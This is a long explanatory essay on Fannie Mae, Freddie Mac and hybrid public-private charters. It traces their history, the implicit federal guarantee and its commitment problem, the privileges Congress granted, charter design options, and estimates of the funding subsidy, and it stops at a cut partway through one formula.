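# Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Hazards of Hybrid Public-Private Charters

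## What a government-sponsored enterprise is and how Fannie Mae became one

A government-sponsored enterprise (GSE) is a privately owned company that the United States Congress charters to serve a public purpose, with legal privileges that ordinary companies lack. The two largest are Fannie Mae, formally the Federal National Mortgage Association, and Freddie Mac, formally the Federal Home Loan Mortgage Corporation. They buy home loans from banks and other lenders, which can then use the cash to make new loans. They do not lend to home buyers themselves. Around 2013 the two companies backed about half of the $11 trillion that American households owed on their homes, according to *Government Sponsored Enterprises*, an overview by the Congressional Budget Office. Both have been under the legal control of their regulator since September 2008, when mortgage losses brought them close to failure.

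The founding laws of government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs) are hybrid charters, which give one organisation both private owners and public duties or privileges. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) describes how hundreds of hybrid bodies surround the federal government, from the Red Cross to the venture capital fund In-Q-Tel. Congress has never settled on criteria for when a GSE is the right choice, and it writes new terms for each one.

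### The parts of the form, and its neighbours

*Government-Sponsored Enterprises (GSEs)* (Kosar, 2008) reproduces the definition of a GSE from a 1990 budget law. Under that definition, a GSE is a federally chartered financial institution, and private parties own its stock and elect most of its board. It makes or guarantees loans for limited purposes, such as credit for one sector, and it borrows without the government's formal promise to repay. It cannot tax, regulate commerce or commit the government's money, and its staff are not federal employees.

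Some scholars think this definition leaves out the main feature. Stanton (1991), in *Federal Supervision of Safety and Soundness of Government-Sponsored Enterprises*, includes in the definition an implicit guarantee, meaning creditors' belief that the government will repay a company's debts even though no law requires it to. Creditors believe this because of the privileges in the company's charter, such as tax exemptions and a credit line at the Treasury. In exchange, Congress restricts the company to a set line of business and gives it a public duty.

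Several other kinds of organization resemble a GSE. A federal agency is part of the executive branch, and the laws on civil service, procurement and budgeting apply to it unless Congress grants an exemption. Those laws apply to a GSE only if Congress says they do. A wholly owned government corporation sells a service and tries to cover its costs, but it is still an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* counted 17 government corporations in 2011, including the Postal Service and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

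Stanton (2002) points out in *Moving Toward More Capable Government* that a contract alone does not make a private firm an instrument of government, even if the firm does only public work. Federal law has to authorise the organisation or direct its activities towards a public purpose. An agency can let a contract lapse and hire a rival, but changing a GSE's duties or privileges generally takes an act of Congress.

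A government-sponsored enterprise most closely resembles a regulated utility. Many electricity companies are privately owned and have a duty to serve the public, but a commission controls their prices or profits. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had public privileges, but no commission controlled their prices or profits. *Remarks by Treasury Secretary Henry M. Paulson, Jr* (January 2009) suggests that Congress might replace them with one or two private companies under a commission that would set a target rate of return.

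### One mortgage, two businesses

Suppose a bank lends a family $200,000 for thirty years at a fixed 6 per cent. (The rates, fees and losses in this example are illustrative.) The family pays about $1,199 a month, of which $1,000 is interest in the first month. The bank gets most of its money from deposits, which customers can withdraw at short notice, so it sells the loan to Fannie Mae rather than wait thirty years for repayment. Fannie Mae may buy the loan only if it falls within the conforming loan limit, the largest mortgage that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can legally buy. The bank keeps collecting the monthly payments for a small fee.

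Fannie Mae then pools the loan with, say, 999 similar ones and issues a mortgage-backed security (MBS), a bond that passes on the payments from the pool. It promises investors that they will be paid even if borrowers do not pay. The Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2016) describes the companies' basic business as buying, pooling and guaranteeing mortgages. Of the family's 6 per cent interest, the bank keeps 0.25 percentage points for collecting payments, Fannie Mae keeps 0.25 as its guarantee fee (roughly $500 a year), and investors receive 5.5.

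That is the guarantee business, and its danger is credit risk. Say the family stops paying when it still owes $190,000, and the house brings in $150,000 after costs. Fannie Mae pays the investors the full $190,000 and loses $40,000, which is a year's fees on eighty loans. Before overheads, the business makes money in any year when fewer than one borrower in eighty defaults with a loss of this size. It can lose a great deal when house prices fall nationwide, because more borrowers default and each default costs more. The investors who hold the bond bear the risk from changing interest rates.

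The company can also use borrowed money to keep the loan or buy mortgage bonds, which together make up its retained portfolio. After the bank takes its quarter point, the loan yields 5.75 per cent. If Fannie Mae can borrow at 5 per cent, it earns 0.75 percentage points, or about $1,500 a year, three times the guarantee fee. Every tenth of a point off its borrowing cost adds another $200 a year, so cheap credit raises profits most in this business.

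Holding the loan carries the same credit risk plus interest-rate risk. If Fannie Mae borrowed for two years and rates have since risen to 7 per cent, it must borrow again at 7 per cent to keep a loan that yields 5.75 per cent, and it loses $2,500 a year until the family moves or pays off the loan. If it borrows for thirty years instead and rates fall, the family can refinance, leaving the company with expensive debt and only lower-yielding loans to buy. Hedging contracts can cover part of the gap, but they cost money.

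The sharp rise in interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s came close to a natural experiment on this point, because Fannie Mae was holding its mortgages while Freddie Mac was selling most of its own as securities. Fannie Mae came under severe strain and Freddie Mac was relatively unaffected, according to *A Brief History of the Housing Government-Sponsored Enterprises*, by the inspector general's office of the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which now regulates both companies. The government helped Fannie Mae through with tax benefits and lenient supervision. *Fannie and Freddie*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wants both companies closed, says that Fannie Mae was insolvent and that a fully private firm in that condition would probably not have survived. In 1981 Fannie Mae began guaranteeing securities too. By the end of 1990, according to Stanton,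 it had $300 billion of guaranteed securities and $133 billion of assets, compared with $316 billion and $41 billion for Freddie Mac.

### From federal agency to shareholder company

Before the 1930s an American home buyer typically put down about half the price and borrowed the rest for ten years or less, with a large final payment. By early 1933 the government estimated that 20 to 25 per cent of the country's home mortgage debt was in default. Congress responded by creating several institutions, including the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which from 1934 insured lenders against losses on the mortgages it approved.

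The same 1934 law offered a hybrid charter, under which any private group with enough capital could apply to run a "national mortgage association" that would buy and sell home loans. Savings and loan associations, known as thrifts, opposed the plan because they saw a competitor, and Stanton records that the final law dropped the tax exemptions in the original bill. Nobody applied. This suggests, but does not prove, that investors need privileges before they will take on a public duty, since the pessimism of the period also discouraged applicants.

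In 1938 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending body, set up Fannie Mae as a subsidiary to buy loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA). From 1948 Fannie Mae also bought loans backed by the Veterans Administration (VA). In 1954 Congress gave it mixed ownership, with the government holding preferred stock and private investors holding nonvoting common stock. Congress also exempted it from state and local taxes, except those on real property.

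In 1968 Congress split the organisation in two. The Government National Mortgage Association (Ginnie Mae) stayed inside the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and guaranteed securities made up of government-backed loans. Fannie Mae became a company owned entirely by its shareholders, though HUD could require it to devote a reasonable portion of its purchases to low- and moderate-income housing. By 1991 shareholders elected thirteen of its eighteen directors and the President appointed the other five, but all eighteen owed their legal duty to the company and its shareholders.

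The sale also took Fannie Mae's borrowing off the federal budget. Accounts of 1968 commonly treat this as one of the motives, but the FHFA Office of Inspector General describes it only as a result. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the White House budget office left GSEs out of its totals because they were privately owned. This budget treatment plainly mattered in 1987 and 1989, when Congress set up two financing shells to pay for the collapse of the thrifts. Kosar writes that they got GSE status so that their funding would not look like federal borrowing. Stanton estimated that the Treasury could have raised the same money at an interest rate perhaps half a percentage point lower.

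Congress created Freddie Mac in 1970 at the urging of the thrifts, which wanted a buyer for their long-term mortgages. The twelve Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to thrifts and other mortgage lenders, put in $100 million and owned it. In 1989, Congress turned it into a shareholder-owned company like Fannie Mae, partly to help resolve the thrift crisis, according to James Lockhart, the first director of FHFA.

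Until 1970, Fannie Mae bought loans insured by the FHA or backed by the VA, so the government bore much of the risk of default. The 1970 law also let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy conventional mortgages, which the government does not insure or back. Fannie Mae, a private company with public privileges, was then taking credit risk of its own.

The Federal Home Loan Banks, owned by their borrowers, are a third housing enterprise. Outside housing, Congress has created government-sponsored enterprises such as the Farm Credit System, also owned by its borrowers, and Farmer Mac, which deals in farm mortgages. Sallie Mae, which dealt in student loans, was formerly one.

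### Timeline

The dates of the main laws follow FHFA's own chronology.

- 1932: Congress creates the Federal Home Loan Banks.
- 1934: Congress creates the FHA and offers charters for private mortgage associations, which nobody takes up.
- 1938: The Reconstruction Finance Corporation sets up Fannie Mae.
- 1954: Congress gives Fannie Mae mixed public and private ownership.
- 1968: Congress splits off Ginnie Mae and hands Fannie Mae to private shareholders.
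- 1970: Congress creates Freddie Mac and lets both companies buy conventional mortgages.
- 1971: Freddie Mac issues the first MBS made up of conventional loans.
- 1981: Fannie Mae enters the guarantee business after heavy portfolio losses.
- 1989: Congress makes Freddie Mac a shareholder company.
- 1992: Congress creates a safety regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and orders housing goals.
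- 2003: Freddie Mac discloses improper accounting.
- 2006: OFHEO reports that Fannie Mae's senior managers manipulated its earnings.
- July 2008: Congress replaces OFHEO with FHFA, which has stronger powers.
- 6 September 2008: FHFA takes control of both companies.
- 2012: The Treasury and FHFA agree that nearly all the companies' profits will go to the Treasury.
- 2019: The Treasury and FHFA begin to let the companies keep earnings and rebuild capital.
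- October 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects to tackle their ownership "the next year, the year after", as Mueller reports in *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (2026).
- November 2026: The push to privatise them has collapsed, according to Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae*.

### What the companies achieved

The original aim was to replace a patchwork of local mortgage markets, where the price and supply of loans varied widely, with a national one. Kosar, writing in the week of the takeover, still judged the GSEs remarkably successful at this. Observers widely credit them with lowering the cost of mortgages and connecting home lending to the general capital markets. They also kept buying mortgages when others stopped. Paulson gives their share of new mortgage business as 46 per cent in the second quarter of 2007 and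 84 per cent a year later, and believed that mortgage finance would essentially have dried up without them.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac helped establish the thirty-year fixed-rate mortgage, but their role is easy to overstate. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a Depression-era agency, introduced the long-term, fixed-rate loan that borrowers pay off in instalments, and the FHA spread it. Fannie Mae, and later Freddie Mac, stood ready to buy these loans from lenders. A bank funded by short-term deposits takes a serious risk when it holds a thirty-year loan at a fixed rate, and it can avoid that risk by selling the loan. This helped make such loans an ordinary product for lenders across the country.

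It is unclear how much of this is evidence for the hybrid form. In its own history, Fannie Mae takes credit for financing the homes of millions of soldiers who returned from the Second World War, but it was a federal agency for much of that period. Ginnie Mae, which has never had private shareholders, guaranteed mortgage securities before Fannie Mae did. The best evidence for the hybrid form comes from the conventional mortgage market after 1970, where private owners put up capital and the companies grew larger than most people would have expected of an agency.

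### The decisions a drafter faces

Stanton's 2002 guide lists eight questions for designing a private body with a public purpose, starting with whether the purpose is public at all and ending with what should happen once that purpose is no longer a priority. Their order matters because early choices in a charter narrow the later ones. None of the eight is specifically about insolvency or lobbying, but the history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gives reason to add both.

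1. Does the task need a specially chartered private company, or would an agency, a government corporation, a contract or a regulated utility do?
2. Which privileges will the company get, and what will its creditors conclude from them?
3. What are those privileges worth in money, and how much of that should reach the public rather than shareholders and managers?
4. How much of their own capital must the owners put at risk, and which activities are off limits? A company with only a guarantee business is a different animal from one that also runs a large portfolio.
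5. What is the public duty, in terms specific enough for an outsider to check?
6. Who supervises the company, with what powers and whose money?
7. What may the company do to influence the politicians who can rewrite its charter?
8. If it fails, who takes the losses, and who runs it the next morning?
9. When does the arrangement end, and who has the authority to end it?

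## Choosing the charter's privileges, and how an unwritten guarantee follows

The implicit guarantee behind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac grew out of a set of legal privileges, most of them modest on their own. Phaup catalogued them for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in *Assessing the Public Costs and Benefits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (1996), and Lucas and Phaup updated the list in *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs* (2001).

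### What Congress granted

| Privilege | What it did |
|---|---|
| A credit line at the Treasury of up to $2.25 billion for each company | Offered emergency cash if the Treasury agreed to lend |
| Exemption from state and local income tax | Raised profits directly |
| Exemption from registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Saved fees and spared the companies the risk disclosures that other issuers must make |
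| Eligibility for Federal Reserve purchases, and as collateral for Federal Reserve loans | Made the debt easy to sell or borrow against |
| Use of the Federal Reserve as fiscal agent | Put the securities on the same transfer system as Treasury debt |
| Eligibility as collateral for public deposits | Let banks use the debt to protect the government's own money |
| No limit on holdings by federally regulated banks and thrifts | Opened a very large pool of buyers |
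| Lower capital requirements for banks that held the companies' mortgage-backed securities | Let banks accept a lower yield |

Only a few of these privileges saved the companies money directly. The tax and registration exemptions made up less than a tenth of the total subsidy that Lucas and Phaup estimated for 2000. Nearly all the rest came from the companies' ability to borrow and sell guarantees on better terms.

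The credit line was far too small to rescue either company. At the end of 2000 Fannie Mae had $675 billion of assets and had guaranteed another $707 billion of securities held by other investors, so the line covered about one dollar in 600. But no ordinary mortgage lender had such a line, so it mattered as a symbol. A former chief executive of Freddie Mac, writing in the Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse*, counts it among the main reasons markets inferred a guarantee.

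The rules for banks that held Fannie Mae's securities probably did more than any other privilege to make a rescue likely. A bank that needed $4 million of its own capital behind $100 million of private mortgage bonds needed less than $2 million behind the same amount of Fannie Mae's. The law also let a bank put as much of its money as it liked into Fannie Mae's debt, which it forbids for an ordinary company's bonds. Banks therefore had good reason to hold a lot of that debt, and because the government insured their deposits, a default by Fannie Mae would have exposed it to the banks' losses.

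Privileges like these are hard to withdraw. In May 1991, SEC chairman Richard Breeden proposed ending the registration exemption so that investors would know more about the companies, but Stanton records that no action followed. Fannie Mae voluntarily registered its stock in March 2003, according to *Fussing and Fuming over Fannie and Freddie* (Frame and White, 2005), but the exemption stayed in the law.

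### Why investors ignored the disclaimer

Every prospectus for the companies' securities carried a statement that the United States did not guarantee them. Investors had several reasons to discount it, including the exemptions themselves. Lucas and Phaup suggest an investor might reason that the government makes issuers register securities, and limits what banks may hold, to prevent losses, so it would hardly have waived those safeguards for securities it thought risky. The government even accepted the companies' securities as collateral for its own deposits.

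The other reasons, according to Seiler, Trechter and colleagues in *Controlling the Risks of Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (1991), were support in Congress for the enterprises' public purposes and the volume of their obligations, which exceeded $980 billion at the end of 1990.

The companies' exemptions are weaker evidence of a guarantee than their size. Congress grants favours for many reasons, so a tax break is a poor sign that it would pay a company's debts. The argument from size does not depend on the charter. An investor who dismissed every privilege as a political favour could still have inferred a guarantee from the damage a default might do to banks and home lending.

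The companies had no interest in clearing up the confusion. Frame and White quote Richard Carnell, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, who accused them of a "double game" in which they assured Congress and the press that the government was not responsible for their debts while assuring Wall Street that it was.

### The commitment problem

Size matters because of when the government has to act on its promise. Suppose an enterprise owes $1,000 billion and its assets have fallen to $940 billion. A rescue would cost the Treasury $60 billion. A default would cost the economy $200 billion, because banks that hold the debt would fail and mortgage lending would stop. (All these numbers are invented.)

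In the first stage, the government announces that it will never rescue the company, and creditors decide what interest to charge. In the second stage, the company fails and the government decides what to do. By then the creditors have already lent the money, so refusing a rescue cannot make them more careful about those loans. A rescue would cost $60 billion and a refusal $200 billion, so the government pays. Refusing is harder still because the $60 billion moves from taxpayers to creditors and is not a loss to the economy as a whole.

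Creditors can foresee all this in the first stage, so they expect a rescue and lend at close to the Treasury's rate regardless of the announcement.

A government that cares about its reputation would also consider the reckless lending a rescue might encourage. If that lending later cost another $80 billion, the total would be $140 billion, and the government would still pay. It would refuse only if it put the future damage above $140 billion, and officials with a few days to prevent a banking crisis are unlikely to give distant harms that much weight.

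If the company were smaller, owing $10 billion with a shortfall of $0.6 billion, a default would do $0.2 billion of damage because no bank holds much of the debt. The government would let it fail, and creditors should believe an announcement that there will be no rescue. Such a promise can therefore be sincere when Congress writes the charter but worthless thirty years later. Belief in a rescue also reinforces itself, since it makes borrowing cheap, which lets the company grow and raises the cost of a default. Stanton observed in 1991 that the government becomes less able to hint that it would refuse a rescue as the outstanding debt increases.

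Congress could change two numbers in the example by law. It could raise the cost of a rescue, for instance by forbidding one, but a later Congress can repeal the ban in a week. It could also reduce the damage from a default by writing rules that keep a failed enterprise operating while its creditors take losses. If those rules cut the damage from $200 billion to $40 billion, refusing a rescue would cost less than granting one.

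### The precedents of 1981 and 1987

Creditors' first practical evidence of the unwritten guarantee came from Fannie Mae's interest-rate losses. By 1981 the company's liabilities exceeded its assets by $10.8 billion at market value.

Fannie Mae's published accounts looked much better, showing total losses of a little over $350 million across the four loss-making years between 1981 and 1985, according to GAO figures cited by the Heritage Foundation. This was because accounting rules let a company value a mortgage at roughly what it had paid, even when nobody would pay that price any more. The rules allowed Fannie Mae's lenient supervisors to wait, and the tax relief effectively let the company avoid federal income tax for up to ten years.

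Investors kept lending at relatively low rates throughout. The stock market still valued the company at $500 million in 1981, even though its net worth was minus $10.8 billion. Phaup reasons that shareholders must have counted an asset worth $11.3 billion that appeared in no accounts, and that government support was the obvious candidate. Part of that value may have been a bet that interest rates would fall. Rates did eventually fall, which saved the company, so creditors saw the government tolerate insolvency but never saw it pay the company's debts.

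When Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest American banking organisation, failed in 1984, the government protected its uninsured creditors and even the creditors of its parent company. The chief regulator of national banks told Congress that the largest banks were too big for the government to let fail. Stanton points out that Continental had $41 billion of assets, about a tenth of Fannie Mae's size at the end of the decade.

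The Farm Credit System was the closest precedent, because it was itself a GSE. In the 1970s its banks priced loans on the average cost of all their outstanding debt, most of which dated from years of lower rates. By 1981 they were charging almost five percentage points less than commercial lenders on farm real estate loans, and borrowers moved to them in large numbers. When interest rates fell, the system was left with expensive long-term debt, and its better customers refinanced elsewhere. The farm economy also slumped, and the system lost $4.6 billion in 1985 and 1986.

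It is debatable how much the guarantee contributed to this. *Assisting the Farm Credit System* (1987) blames falling land prices and a weak farm economy, as well as badly timed bond sales and liberal lending. A careful lender would also have suffered, but creditors who feared for their money would have objected to the pricing policy long before 1985.

Their behaviour afterwards is more telling. The regulator announced that the system would need a large infusion of federal money within two years. Its borrowing costs rose somewhat, but Stanton found that it still borrowed at lower rates than most private corporations. GAO's *Options for Dealing With Farm Credit System Problems* (1987) explains why investors stayed calm: a default would have seriously disrupted farm lending and endangered other federal lending institutions. The reasoning is the same as in the $200 billion example.

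In December 1987 Congress passed a rescue that let a new corporation sell up to $4 billion of fifteen-year bonds with a full Treasury guarantee and pass the money to the failing lenders, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *The Agricultural Credit Act of 1987* (1988). The Treasury covered all the interest for the first five years and up to half for the next five, and the Farm Credit System had to repay the Treasury for it later. The rescue was cheap compared with others. The system used only $1.3 billion and finished repaying it in 2005, according to *Farm debt crisis part 3* (2008) by Yankee Farm Credit, one of its member lenders. Holders of ordinary Farm Credit bonds did not lose money, even though they had no legal claim on the Treasury.

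### Ratings, interest rates and market discipline

Creditors' confidence showed in the companies' borrowing rates. Frame and White put the rating that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have earned on their own at about AA- or less, below the top grade of AAA. But the companies usually borrowed at lower rates than AAA corporations, and at slightly higher rates than the Treasury. Phaup calls this position "super Aaa", which is not a grade that rating agencies award. The Congressional Budget Office's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* (2004) puts the funding advantage at 0.41 percentage points on debt and 0.30 on mortgage-backed securities.

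The companies replied that investors accepted lower rates because the companies' own efficiency had made the debt easy to trade. Lucas and Phaup concede that this could bias their estimate upwards, but note that the large financial firms in the comparison also managed their debt to make it easy to trade. The two insolvency episodes are better evidence than the averages, because ease of trading might explain a few tenths of a percentage point for a healthy company, but not why anyone would lend at low rates to an insolvent one.

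Congress wanted the low rates that came from investors' belief in a government guarantee, but the same belief removed market discipline, the pressure from creditors who charge more, or stop lending, when a borrower takes more risk. For example, a company with $100 billion of assets, $99 billion of debt and $1 billion of shareholders' money could make a bet that is equally likely to gain $3 billion or lose $4 billion. The bet loses $500 million on average, but shareholders cannot lose more than their $1 billion. They are equally likely to gain $3 billion or lose $1 billion, so they gain $1 billion on average.

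The other $3 billion of the possible loss falls on someone else. Creditors who expected to bear it would need an extra $3 billion of interest whenever the bet paid off to break even. That would take the shareholders' entire gain, so the company would not make the bet. Creditors who expect a rescue do not demand the extra interest.

These proportions are realistic. Stanton reports that in 1990 shareholders' equity at each company was less than one per cent of its assets and outstanding guarantees. He also allows that managers may be prudent anyway, and the charter gave them some reason to be. At the end of 1995 the stock market valued Fannie Mae at three times the net worth on its balance sheet, and shareholders stood to lose that premium if the company failed. The guarantee therefore did not make recklessness inevitable, but it left managers and the federal supervisor to restrain the company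 without help from the bond market.

The guarantee was also open-ended. Each company could increase its subsidy by issuing more debt, without a vote in Congress. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote in a 2000 letter quoted by Lucas and Phaup that market perceptions, rather than legislation, determined the size of the subsidy.

### Four choices for the drafter

The first option is to write the guarantee down and charge for it. Taxpayers already bear the risk under an implicit guarantee, so the best argument for an explicit one is that they would be paid for it. Phaup compares the free use of the government's credit to giving an aluminium producer free hydroelectric power, which takes no cash from the Treasury but which other firms would have paid for. Congress could also see the size of a written guarantee and limit it. Borrowing costs should fall a little further, because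 investors would no longer have to guess whether the government backs the debt.

Setting the fee is the hard part. Bernard Sharfman, who worked at Fannie Mae from 1988 to 1997, argues in the R Street Institute's *Four Inconvenient Truths about Fannie and Freddie* that the premium would always be too low, because the true price would push mortgage rates above what voters would tolerate. He would charge one anyway, limit the companies' size, and put them under full public ownership. The right fee also depends on how much risk the companies take. Phaup likens the government to someone who has promised a casino to cover a friend's losing bets and is exposed to larger losses whenever the friend raises the stakes. A flat fee would not reduce the companies' incentive to take risks.

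The second option is a capped guarantee, and the bonds that financed the Farm Credit rescue are a good model. Congress backed $2.8 billion at first and allowed another $1.2 billion only after notice that the money was needed. A cap has the advantage of putting a known limit on the public's exposure, and anyone who wants a larger guarantee must request it.

A limit on how much debt the company may issue is much more believable than a limit on what the Treasury will pay, because it keeps the company small enough for the government to let it fail. The $2.25 billion credit line was a cap of sorts on Treasury support, but investors read it as a sign that more would follow. In the earlier example, a government that had promised at most $20 billion would still face a $60 billion shortfall and a $200 billion crisis, and would find the other $40 billion. The 1987 law also set up an insurance fund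 for ordinary Farm Credit bonds, with yearly premiums of 0.15 per cent of sound loans and 0.25 per cent of troubled ones until the fund reached 2 per cent of the system's debt. Such a fund is far better than none, but the Congressional Research Service's *Farm Credit System* (2016) still described an implicit guarantee behind the system almost thirty years later.

A third choice is to grant no privileges and pass a credible law for handling failure. Only this option gives creditors a reason to monitor the companies again, and it lets rivals compete on equal terms. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wanted Congress to strip Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac of their privileges and make them fully private. Phaup strengthened the case in 1996 by observing that private firms were already pooling and selling mortgages without subsidy in the parts of the market the two companies could not enter.

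Removing the privileges is easier than removing the implicit guarantee. The government protected creditors of Continental Illinois's parent company because of the bank's size, even though the company had no government-sponsored charter. Without a workable law for handling its failure, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lacked until 2008, a large company with no special privileges would still acquire an implicit guarantee. A charter with few privileges might also attract no investors, as happened in 1934. Sharfman expects that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would fail without federal support. If he is right, the public purpose needs a subsidy, and Congress should decide openly how much to spend.

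The last option is deliberate ambiguity, which is roughly what Congress chose, and it has more merit than it is usually given credit for. According to the Furman Center's account, the aim in 1968 was to keep Fannie Mae borrowing almost as cheaply as the Treasury while taking its debt off the federal budget, and for decades the arrangement did both. Ambiguity also lets the government wait until a rescue is needed before deciding whether to provide one. If creditors think a rescue is only 50 per cent likely, they will still charge for half of the loss they would expect without one, which preserves some market discipline.

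The odds of a rescue are hard to keep at 50 per cent, because every rescue and every year of growth raises them. Ambiguity also makes it harder to learn from failure. The Federal Land Banks, founded in 1916, were the first enterprises of this kind, and they became insolvent in the Depression. *Rise and Fall of the First Government-Sponsored Enterprise* argues that later reformers could keep copying the model despite this failure because the implicit guarantee was so opaque. A drafter who still prefers ambiguity should cap the company's debt in the charter, while the company is small and has few allies in Congress.

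## Estimating what the guarantee is worth and who gets the benefit

The government never charged Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the support that creditors expected, so economists have had to infer what it was worth. The basic method starts from the funding advantage, the gap between the interest rate a company pays and the rate it would pay without expected government support:

annual subsidy = funding advantage × debt that benefits from it

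Don Layton, a former chief executive of Freddie Mac, does this calculation for 2005 in the Furman Center account. The two companies' retained portfolios came to almost $1.6 trillion. Layton assumes that 85 per cent of this was discretionary investment, and takes a funding advantage of 0.40 percentage points from a later estimate for the Federal Home Loan Banks. Multiplying these figures gives a gain from cheaper borrowing of about $5.4 billion, just over half of the companies' $10.1 billion pre-tax profit that year.

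In this calculation, each hundredth of a percentage point in the funding advantage is worth $136 million a year, so small errors matter. The calculation also leaves out the guarantee business and the gain from low capital requirements. An internal analysis that Layton ordered when he became chief executive gives the result some support. It attributed almost all of the portfolio's profits to cheap debt and very little to skill at investing.

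### Measuring the funding advantage

Nobody has observed the rate that Fannie Mae would pay without support, so Lucas and Phaup looked for private firms with the rating that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have earned on their own, AA- or a little lower. They used 70 large financial firms, eight rated around AA and 62 around A. On long-term bonds issued between 1995 and 1999, the two companies paid 0.47 percentage points less than these firms. For short-term debt, Lucas and Phaup used a difference of 0.15 points, the middle of a range from a study that Freddie Mac had commissioned. They treated 80 per cent of the debt as long-term, which gives an average difference of 0.8 × 0.47 + 0.2 × 0.15, or about 0.41 percentage points.

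One worry is that most of the comparison firms were rated below AA-, which would exaggerate the gap. Passmore, a Federal Reserve economist, largely settles this in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (2005). His comparison with financial firms rated AAA and AA still showed a gap of 0.42 percentage points on long-term debt and about 0.40 overall.

The companies' objection about short-term debt was stronger. At the end of 1999, 41 per cent of Fannie Mae's debt and 49 per cent of Freddie Mac's was nominally short-term. Both companies used swaps, contracts that exchange one stream of interest payments for another, to turn most of it into long-term borrowing. They argued that they had no special advantage in the swap market, so their advantage on this debt was only the 0.15 points. Lucas and Phaup replied that a company would hardly settle for 0.15 points when it could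 issue long-term bonds and gain 0.47. Their reply is a reasonable inference about motives rather than a measurement. If the companies were right, the overall advantage would be about 0.33 points, and Layton's figure of $5.4 billion would fall to about $4.5 billion.

A simple average of the gap over time also creates a bias in the other direction. It probably understates the benefit because it gives too little weight to the periods when the companies borrowed most. The gap widens in a financial scare, when investors rush into safe bonds, and the companies seem to have used two such episodes after mid-1998 to borrow more and buy more mortgages.

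The advantage on mortgage-backed securities is much less certain. Lucas and Phaup estimated it at 0.30 points by assuming that borrowers gained 0.25 points and that the companies kept 0.05 points of their guarantee fee of about 0.20. Because this total depends on an estimate of what borrowers received, it cannot serve as an independent check on how the subsidy was divided. If borrowers had gained only 0.07 points, the total would be 0.12.

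### Three studies for Congress

Phaup's 1996 study for CBO multiplied one year's funding advantage by all the securities outstanding and estimated the 1995 subsidy to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac at about $6.5 billion. Borrowers received roughly $4.4 billion of this and the companies kept $2.1 billion, or nearly one dollar for every two they passed on.

A company that sells a ten-year bond at a low rate secures ten years of savings that day, but a single-year sum counts only the first year's savings and also includes savings from bonds sold long ago. In 2001, Lucas and Phaup instead counted only each year's new business and added up its savings over the life of the mortgages, which they assumed to be seven years on average. They discounted the future savings because a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar today.

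For 2000, the three housing enterprises (Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Home Loan Banks) had $375 billion of new debt on this measure. A saving of 0.41 per cent on that debt comes to $1.54 billion in the first year, and less in each later year as families pay off their loans. Discounted at 6.3 per cent, the savings over all years are worth $8.8 billion. Adding the savings on mortgage-backed securities and the tax and registration exemptions brings the total to $13.6 billion. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accounted for $10.6 billion of this, of which $6.7 billion went to borrowers and $3.9 billion to the companies.

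This table supports two different estimates of the share of the subsidy that reached mortgage borrowers. CBO reported a little more than half, because it included the Home Loan Banks, whose members also make other kinds of loans. A member of the U.S. House of Representatives left the banks out and told a hearing that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed on about two-thirds.

In 2004 the Congressional Budget Office applied the same method to 2003 and found a total of $23 billion. Borrowers received $13.6 billion, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept a little over $6 billion, and the rest went to the Home Loan Banks' members and their other customers. The total had risen nearly 70 per cent in three years, mostly because the enterprises grew rapidly. It depends heavily on the seven-year assumption, and would be $46 billion if the enterprises replaced each maturing bond, as they always had.

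### Comparing mortgages on either side of the loan limit

How the guarantee's benefit is split between borrowers and shareholders depends on how far the companies lowered mortgage rates. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing rates on loans just below and just above the conforming loan limit, the largest loan the companies could buy, which was $275,000 for a single-family home in 2001. Loans above the limit are called jumbo loans. If a $270,000 loan has a lower interest rate than a $280,000 loan, the companies' cheap funding might explain the difference.

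The Congressional Budget Office's *Interest Rate Differentials Between Jumbo and Conforming Mortgages, 1995-2000* (2001) calls this gap a rough measure of the benefit to borrowers. CBO's best estimate of the gap was 0.22 percentage points. Lucas and Phaup added 0.03 because the Home Loan Banks probably lowered jumbo rates a little too, giving the 0.25 used in the 2001 and 2004 studies.

The two groups of borrowers differ, however. Suppose two families are each buying a $350,000 house. One has $80,000 in savings and borrows $270,000. The other has $70,000 and borrows $280,000. The second family would like the cheaper loan but doesn't have the extra $5,000 it needs to get under the limit. If the lender charges it more because its finances are tighter, anyone who simply compares the two rates will attribute the whole difference to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Passmore argues that loans near the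 limit might therefore be the worst ones to compare. Anyone who can easily get under the limit will do so, and those just above it may differ in ways that lenders can see but researchers can't.

Jumbo and conforming loans also differ in their transaction costs, credit risks and chances of early repayment. Lenders may also pay more to fund jumbo loans. Reiss (2010), in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the Future of Federal Housing Finance*, gives this as part of the reason for jumbo loans' higher rates.

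Passmore relied on an analysis he had done with two colleagues, which used mortgage rates from April 1997 to May 2003 to try to separate the companies' effect from these other factors. The raw gap was between 0.15 and 0.18 percentage points, but the companies accounted for only about 0.07 percentage points. Borrowers therefore received roughly 16 per cent of the funding advantage on debt. For a typical conforming mortgage in 2002, that was worth $63 a year after tax, with a plausible range of $32 to $101.

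Passmore then asked how much of the companies' stock market value came from the guarantee. In simplified form, the shareholders' gain in one year is:

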